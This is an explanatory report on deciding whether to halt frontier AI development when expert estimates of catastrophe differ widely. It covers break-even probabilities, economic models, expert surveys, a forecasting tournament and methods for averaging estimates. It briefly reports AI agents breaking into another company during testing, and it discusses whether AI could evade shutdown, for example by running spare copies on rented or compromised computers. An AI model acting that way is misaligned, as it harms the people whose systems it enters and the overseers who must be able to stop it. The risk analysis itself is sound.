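# Deciding whether to halt AI when expert estimates of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude

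## What is a halt decision, and how high must the risk be to justify one?

A halt is a deliberate stop to the training or use of frontier artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. It can be temporary or open-ended, and can involve one developer or many. Most people who want a halt fear a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Expert estimates of that risk range from far below 0.1% to above 50%, and a government or company may have to decide whether to halt before the experts agree. To use any of these estimates, it also needs a threshold, the level of risk at which halting becomes better than continuing. Economists and philosophers who have tried to calculate that threshold disagree about it nearly as much as the experts disagree about the risk.

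### Who can halt what

A single developer can postpone or interrupt a training run. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so even one company's halt can vary in scope as well as length.

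A state can impose a halt on companies that would rather continue. The United States had no such mandate in late 2026. TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, described a voluntary arrangement under which developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that three bills then before Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. If the government could block only a model's release, the developer could still train the model and run it in-house.

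Several states could also halt together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a halt, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, according to the philosopher Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

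None of these actors can avoid the decision by waiting for the experts to agree. Development goes on by default, so a government that waits has chosen to let it continue in the meantime. If the true risk is 10%, spread evenly over ten years, each year of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk. A government that halts until the experts agree has also made a choice, which delays medicines and reduces income. Companies already make this judgement every time they train or release a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies do so implicitly, without stating what level of risk they find acceptable.

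### Probability, odds and expected loss

Nobody can measure how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, because there is no series of past cases to count. The probabilities in this debate are subjective, and each is a number for how strongly one person believes a catastrophe will happen. People in the field call this number a person's p(doom). Someone who says 10% thinks a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten balls.

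Odds express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 10% is 1 to 9, and 0.01% is 1 to 9,999. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so estimates of 0.1% and 10% are two orders of magnitude apart. Some of the best-known low estimates come from superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong measured record on short-range questions.

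Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $1,000, for example, has an expected loss of $100. A halt decision is a choice between a small certain loss and a large uncertain one, and the standard way to make such a choice is to compare expected losses.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if development continues, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the halt, and r the fraction of the risk that the halt removes. C and L must be in the same units, such as dollars, lives or years of life.

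Continuing has an expected loss of pL. Halting costs C for certain and leaves the remaining risk in place, so its expected loss is C + (1 − r)pL. The halt is the better choice when

C + (1 − r)pL < pL.

Subtracting (1 − r)pL from both sides gives C < rpL, and dividing by rL gives

p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the halt, and the halt would remove a third of the risk. The break-even probability is then 1 / (100 × ⅓), or 3%.

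Five invented experts illustrate how disagreement affects a halt decision. They put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, a range of almost four orders of magnitude. With L = 100C and r = ⅓, their estimates lead to the following expected losses.

| Expert's probability | Expected loss if development continues | Expected loss with a halt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01C | 1.01C | continue |
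| 0.1% | 0.1C | 1.07C | continue |
| 1% | 1C | 1.67C | continue |
| 10% | 10C | 7.67C | halt |
| 50% | 50C | 34.33C | halt |

Disagreement about the risk affects the decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even. The experts at 0.01% and 1% differ by a factor of 100, but both favour continuing, and the experts at 10% and 50% both favour halting. The panel splits because the break-even lies between 1% and 10%, and it would split the same way wherever in that range the break-even fell. If a catastrophe were 100,000 times as bad as the halt, the break-even would drop to 0.003% and all five experts would favour halting. If it were only five times as bad, the break-even would be 60% and all five would favour continuing.

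The calculation needs r, the share of the risk that the halt would remove, and a p(doom) does not include it. The halt reduces the risk by r times p, which must exceed 1 percentage point in the 3% example. An expert at 50% might think that other developers would build the same systems anyway, so that this halt would remove only a hundredth of the risk. By her estimate, the halt lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is too little to justify it. A colleague at 2% who thinks the halt would remove three quarters of the risk gets a reduction of 1.5 points and should support it. Ranking the two by p(doom) would wrongly suggest that the first expert has the stronger reason to support the halt. A published p(doom) may also include its author's guess about whether governments will step in, in which case it understates the risk of carrying on without intervention.

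The value of r depends heavily on who halts. One company pausing among several competitors removes little of the total risk unless the others follow or it uses the time to make its own systems safer. A worldwide halt could remove much more, but C would be much higher. Some people argue that a halt could increase the risk. In that case r would be negative, and no value of p would justify halting.

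### Published estimates of the acceptable risk

The 3% figure comes from invented inputs. Several authors have tried to derive real ones, beginning with the Stanford economist Charles Jones. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) assumes that AI raises annual growth in consumption per person from the 2% typical of the past to 10%, and that it carries some chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, since American estimates put a year of life near $250,000 and a year's consumption near $40,000.

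In his simpler model, the risk builds up with each year of use. Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption but carries a small risk of losing lives worth six times consumption. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop at once. The break-even risk today is therefore about 1.7% a year. Jones describes the 1% and 2% as made up for illustration, and expert estimates differ by far more than the gap between them.

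How long to continue in the 1% case depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. The best policy is then to run the AI for 40 years, which carries a total extinction risk of one in three and makes society 55 times richer if it survives. If γ is 2, well-being quickly approaches a ceiling as income grows, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

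Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when AI comes into use, and adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. He also tries an extreme case in which AI delivers infinite consumption immediately. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption |
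|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For γ of 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible, faster growth alone justifies a risk of 2% to 5%, and the example panel divides just as it did at 3%. If AI also halved the death rate, only the expert at 50% would still refuse. Longer lives matter more than greater wealth in this model because they are measured in the same units as extinction, and no ceiling on well-being limits their value.

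Jones's cut-offs are values of C/L in the break-even formula with r equal to 1, because he compares using AI with never using it, which removes the whole risk. If a permanent ban removed only a third of the risk, the 4.9% cut-off would roughly triple. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added safety progress to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for optimal pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal for some settings. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed a one-off risk from advanced AI against the dangers humanity faces anyway, and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

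Bostrom arrives at a much higher cut-off of 97%. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), if it went well, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. None of the five panel members would halt at that cut-off. The result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the same formula would give a cut-off of 33%.

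The 97% break-even applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, but most proposed halts are temporary. On Bostrom's assumptions about one person in 40 dies each year, so postponing the launch by a year gives each living person roughly a 2.5% chance of dying before it. If the year's work removed a third of the risk, the break-even for that one-year halt would be about 7%, and the expert at 10% would join the expert at 50% in favouring it. Bostrom's timing models also usually favour a delay of less than ten years. For many settings of the models, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

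In his essay *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A more technical objection is that Bostrom counts only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might come later, and including them makes L far larger. That does not lower the acceptable risk in every model, though. When Jones gives the future more weight, his cut-off for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. The 91% figure again depends on comparing AI now with AI never. A delay keeps most of the long-run benefit, and Bostrom acknowledges his earlier finding that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower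 the risk of extinction.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, model how fast society should adopt a dangerous technology, so they have no single cut-off for halting. In their model, the technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors of the economy cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so waiting lets society learn before it commits. They start from a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of extinction risk in a survey of AI researchers, because they also want to cover lesser harms. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, and that half of the adopting sectors could not switch back.

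With those numbers, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Faster growth lengthens the process because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Their adoption rule also implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years with slower growth, or the first nine with faster growth. That amounts to a long halt on use, at a probability that is sometimes acceptable in Jones's table. These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting at first, and a disaster hurts society without ending it, so people can still switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that learning does not depend on use, and they note that adopting the technology in a few sectors might be worthwhile if it does.

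They also show that private firms adopt faster than is good for society, because firms bear only part of the damage. In the break-even formula, a firm's loss L is smaller than the public's, so its break-even probability is higher. Binder goes further, arguing that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. A company and a government can therefore agree on p and still disagree about whether to halt.

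Regulators of other dangerous industries set limits far below any of these figures, and Koessler and colleagues collected several. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits in various industries ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

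AI would fail such a test even on the estimate of the most optimistic member of the example panel. A 0.01% chance of extinction over a century is about one in a million a year. That equals the loosest of those limits for an accident killing 1,000 people, and extinction would kill about eight million times as many. A regulator who applied the limits to AI would therefore halt it whichever expert was right. Koessler and colleagues do not propose this. They think AI may promise benefits that no other industry can match, which would justify a looser limit, and they set no number of their own.

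Developers have not set a limit on risk either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that most use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which extra safeguards become necessary. Koessler and colleagues would use a limit on risk to help set those thresholds, but would not let it settle a decision alone while estimates of AI risk remain so unreliable. They also want the limit fixed before anyone estimates the risk, because a company that already has its estimate has a strong incentive to declare it acceptable.

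## How far apart are the experts, and why have they not converged?

Real estimates of the risk vary at least as widely as those of the example panel. Between 2022 and 2026, the median estimates of different groups ranged from 0.12% to 25%. Part of that gap exists because the groups did not all estimate the same event, but a large gap remains when they do. Twenty-two people from opposite ends of the range debated the risk for eight weeks in 2023, using a single definition of catastrophe, and the two sides' medians were still more than 150 times apart at the end.

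### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was 5%. The mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave very large numbers, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

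That median had also been 5% in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, although researchers moved their date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047. Their risk estimates therefore depended on more than how soon they expected powerful machines.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The organisers wrote to 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, respondents gave a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%. If a government's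 break-even probability were 10%, about half of these respondents would put the risk at or above it and half below.

These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They predate the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, and the public warnings that followed. Opinion may have shifted since.

Support for slowing down did not grow between 2023 and 2024, although the median risk estimate doubled. AI Impacts also asked respondents what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, assuming any change affected all projects equally. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% something faster. In 2024, 34% preferred slower progress, though within that group support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

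Cybernews, an online publication, found more support for slowing or stopping in October 2026. It questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Of these, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of frontier systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. The first two figures add up to 55%, but with so few respondents the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even in a random sample, so the true share could be above or below half. The survey also doesn't show how much opinion moved after 2024, because Cybernews asked different people a different question.

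### What safety specialists and public critics say

People who work on AI risk for a living give higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in that field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The organisers warned that such a group probably over-represents people who already think the risk deserves their attention.

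The attendees also disagreed strongly among themselves. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more. In odds, 5% is 1 to 19 and 95% is 19 to 1, so the highest odds were 361 times the lowest.

Several employees of AI companies gave estimates in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he also described the risk from present models as low. His estimate therefore concerns systems not yet built. On his view, halting training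 would address most of the danger, while halting the use of existing models would address very little of it.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Both spoke in interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports their estimates without saying what period they cover. Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more willing to appear.

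Others describe the risk only in words. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). By contrast, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), he accepts that AI systems can already improve some of their own components, but denies that this comes close to a process that keeps improving itself without human direction. He compares the problem with the origin of life, where he says chemists have made progress on separate components of a cell for decades but cannot yet make them sustain one another as a living system.

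The optimists the Los Angeles Times describes give other reasons. They argue that people adjust to dangers as they emerge, as they did with the Y2K bug, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world.

A decision-maker cannot get a number from any of this. Someone who uses the word "irresponsible" could privately estimate one in a million or 2%, and a break-even of 1% lies between them. Hubinger, Irving and Nanda gave figures and Klainerman did not. If that pattern is general, a list of public p(doom)s will overstate how pessimistic people working in the field are.

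### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more than one-off answers. Specialists and superforecasters spent several months estimating threats to humanity, with incentives to explain their forecasts, persuade one another and change their minds. Few changed their estimates much. Grace and colleagues list the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

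| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The confidence interval shows how much the median might have changed with a different sample of similar people. The 88 superforecasters are a fairly large group, and their interval is narrow. The 59 specialists are split among AI, nuclear and biological risk, so each group is much smaller, and the interval for the AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10%. The median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's, but a different sample of AI experts could have produced a much smaller or much larger gap.

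Individual answers varied far more than the medians. One reader of the published results pooled the superforecasters and specialists, leaving out seven people who had answered exactly zero. The remaining answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. That range spans more than five orders of magnitude, wider than the example panel's.

All these forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. They are good evidence that informed people disagreed before AI became a mass product, but only weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

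### How much of the gap comes from the question

The medians above answer several different questions.

| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | none | 5% |
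| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | none | 10% |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The question put to the safety leaders did not mention AI. One respondent expected most of the risk to come indirectly, for example through a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, but their median answer is not strictly an estimate of AI risk.

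Estimates of catastrophe can refer to different outcomes. Extinction is a much narrower event than permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" only for a world with no living humans, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked about a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

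One AI safety researcher who commented on the summit results put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. They mostly agreed with an analysis that gives a 25% chance of literal extinction over the centuries after a takeover, which implies about a 9% chance of extinction overall. This person could truthfully report a p(doom) of 35% or 9%, depending on what the questioner meant by doom. The larger number is the relevant one for a halt decision if permanent loss of control is about as bad as extinction, which some attendees doubted. One put extinction below 10% and permanent disempowerment much higher, but added that a future under AI control might still have value.

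*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a probability of catastrophe is uninformative without its time frame and assumptions. Irving's coin-toss estimate shows why, since a 50% risk over ten years would call for very different policies from a 50% risk over a thousand years. Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade comes to about 1% a year. If that rate continued until 2100, the total risk would be 54%, but if the danger belongs to a single transition that ends within the decade, the total would stay near 10%.

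Different deadlines cannot explain every gap, though. A later deadline cannot lower a probability, so Hubinger's estimate for 2100 must be at least 10%. The superforecasters of 2022 gave the same event 0.38%, so they and Hubinger disagree about the risk itself.

An estimate of catastrophe that assumes powerful AI will arrive is higher than one that does not, unless arrival is certain. Suppose an expert sees a 10% risk of catastrophe if high-level machine intelligence arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2100. If any catastrophe would soon follow arrival, her overall estimate of the risk by 2100 is 5%. A colleague who agrees about the danger but is sure the technology will arrive by then would say 10%.

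Survey answers about when advanced AI will arrive also depend heavily on wording. According to Portfolio, researchers in the 2024 survey gave an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task by 2042. They gave the same chance of machines that could do every occupation by 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event, and AI Impacts could not explain the 56-year difference. An expert who used the later date would report only about half of her conditional risk as risk by 2100, compared with most of it if she used the earlier date.

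In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three differently worded questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The table below gives the share of each group that put the risk at 10% or more.

| Question | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 41% |

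The second question produced slightly higher answers than the first, even though it should have produced lower ones, because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Respondents may have found the danger easier to imagine when the question described how it could happen. The question about outcomes assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised the estimates, yet only 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more. This may be because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less room for the worst one. Many researchers evidently do not have a precise estimate in mind that a survey can record.

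Some surveys that seem to contradict these results reveal little about how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues review, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. But a person can expect AI to go well and still think the risk of catastrophe is far too high. Among AI Impacts' respondents that year, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Portfolio points out that someone may take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other problems from day to day.

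By a rough calculation, differences in definition and wording could explain only part of the gap. The medians of the safety leaders and the superforecasters, 25% and 0.38%, differ by a factor of 66. Counting loss of control as well as extinction can multiply an estimate by about four, as in the takeover example, and wording moved the median in the 2023 survey from 5% to 10%, a factor of two. Together these effects account for a factor of eight, which leaves the two groups about eight times apart. The calculation favors the verbal explanation, because it assumes that both effects apply in full and in the same direction.

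### Why eight weeks of argument did not close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The concerned participants were specialists found through staff at the institute's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. The two groups read background material, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls.

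All the participants estimated the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people remained alive or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The estimates therefore leave out a world in which AI holds power over billions of living people, which many people would also call a catastrophe.

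The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group moved further in percentage points, but argument seems to have played little part in the change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

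Their lower figures therefore depend partly on governments acting, and a government cannot treat them as a reason to do nothing.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case is not a good explanation for their failure to converge. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also took the subject seriously, and many thought their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. But at the 3% break-even used for the example panel, those two estimates would lead to opposite decisions.

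### The cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would move two disagreeing people closer together. The collaboration identified four long-run cruxes among its participants: how soon AI would be far more capable than humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

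Moderate disagreements on each of these can produce an enormous one overall. The probabilities in the table below are invented, and each assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

| Event | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI far beyond human ability arrives by 2100 | 90% | 40% |
| It develops goals that could lead to extinction | 60% | 15% |
| It is able to kill everyone | 60% | 10% |
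| Society fails to stop it | 60% | 20% |
| All four happen | 19% | 0.12% |

The two forecasters never differ by more than a factor of six on any row, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 162. Settling one of their disagreements would narrow the gap very little. If the sceptic accepted the concerned forecaster's view of when powerful AI will arrive, his final estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.27%.

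Differences in when experts expect human-level AI seem to explain little of their disagreement about risk. Among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing would account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports spring 2026 forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. If expecting faster progress made people more worried, these superforecasters should be more worried than the experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were less worried than experts, although the 2022 and 2026 panels may have had different members, and success at software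 tasks is far from the capabilities that would threaten everyone.

The collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and show who was closer to the truth. One of the best was about tests of autonomous AI by the evaluation organisation METR, then called ARC Evals. The answer depended partly on whether AI systems could avoid being shut down when operating outside a controlled environment. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

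That small figure reflects how rational people update. Someone's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold after hearing the news, weighted by how likely each is. In the institute's example, a concerned participant at 25% sees a 20% chance that a question will resolve reassuringly. If it does, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it does not, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, so although she expects the answer to change her estimate, she cannot expect it, on average, to move her towards the sceptic.

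We should therefore expect news to narrow the gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely that news is. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. The concerned forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will pass some dangerous test by 2030, and the sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance. A pass would raise their estimates of catastrophe to 30% and 0.3%, and a failure would lower them to 17.5% and 0.05%. An observer halfway between their forecasts for the test, at 40%, would expect the concerned forecaster to end at 22.5% on average and the sceptic at 0.15%, so the gap would shrink from 24.9 points to about 22.4. Nearly all of that movement comes from the concerned side. Even if AI passes the test and the sceptic triples his estimate, it rises by only 0.2 percentage points, so a sceptic at this level can change his mind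 a great deal without closing much of the gap in percentage points.

A good crux also needs a clear definition. One reader of the study asked what it would take for an AI to avoid being shut down. Renting computers from several cloud companies and keeping spare copies running might be enough, or the AI might have to break into private, secured computing clusters, which is much harder. If the two sides interpret the test differently, they could see the same result and still disagree about whether AI had passed.

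### Different starting points

The participants also disagreed about which past events AI resembles. The sceptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, so a large and widespread species is unlikely to go extinct rapidly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached most continents. Neither side can test its comparison against an earlier case of machines overtaking their makers, so evidence about current AI models does little to settle which comparison is better.

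The groups also disagreed about theoretical arguments with several logical steps. The concerned participants gave these arguments weight, while the sceptics doubted that they are useful for forecasting, because an error at any step can undo the conclusion. A new theoretical paper on how AI systems acquire goals could therefore strengthen the concerned participants' belief without changing the sceptics' minds.

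Both groups also expected their opinions to depend on their peers' opinions, and whether those peers changed their views on AI risk by 2030 was one of the more informative cruxes for each side. The institute thought the more likely explanation was that participants would treat a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence. This is reasonable for an individual, but it slows agreement within a community because each member may be waiting for the others to change their minds. Many researchers also discount the worries of people outside their field. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

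The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Because the institute changed both the harms and the period, the study cannot show which change narrowed the gap. The result suggests that many sceptics see a substantial chance of AI eventually doing serious damage, and doubt mainly that it will wipe out humanity this century.

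Agreement about the risk over a thousand years is of limited use to a government considering a halt now. If most of the risk in the sceptics' 30% estimate lies centuries ahead, later generations will have time to act, and stopping development today may remove little of it. The concerned participants put 20 of their 40 percentage points on a catastrophe before 2100, if the two estimates can be compared directly.

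Most of the collaboration's near-term questions will resolve in 2030. The institute leaves open how much the answers should change anyone's estimate for 2100, even if one side has predicted the AI of 2030 much better than the other.

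## What happens if the estimates are averaged?

Averaging turns a panel's estimates into one number that a government or company can compare with its break-even probability. When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the averaging method can determine whether that comparison favors halting. The example panel's five estimates average 12.2% by one standard method and 1.0% by another.

### Three averages of one panel

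The median is the middle estimate when the estimates are ranked by size. For the panel, it is 1%. With an even number of estimates, the median is the midpoint of the middle two.

The linear pool is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

(0.01% + 0.1% + 1% + 10% + 50%) / 5 = 12.2%.

Taking the geometric mean of odds means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the fifth root (for five experts) and converting the result back to a probability. The panel's odds are roughly 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 1.12 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its fifth root is 0.0102, which corresponds to a probability of 1.0%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so statisticians also call the method logarithmic pooling. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 10%. Very low estimates therefore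 affect the result much more under logarithmic pooling than under linear pooling, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains.

At a break-even of 3%, a decision-maker who uses the linear pool would halt, while one who uses the median or the geometric mean of odds would continue. The same would be true at any break-even between about 1% and 12%, which includes the break-evens of 2% to 5% in Jones's model when AI brings only faster growth.

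The choice of averaging method matters much less when the estimates are close together. Four published estimates of the chance of nuclear war in a given year run from 0.39% to 2.21%. Their linear pool is 1.1% and their geometric mean of odds is 0.84%.

### How far one expert can move the answer

The table shows what happens to each average when one member of the panel leaves or changes her mind.

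| Panel | Median | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 1% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Without the expert at 50% | 0.55% | 2.8% | 0.32% |
| Without the expert at 0.01% | 5.5% | 15.3% | 3.2% |
| Lowest expert says one in a billion | 1% | 12.2% | 0.1% |

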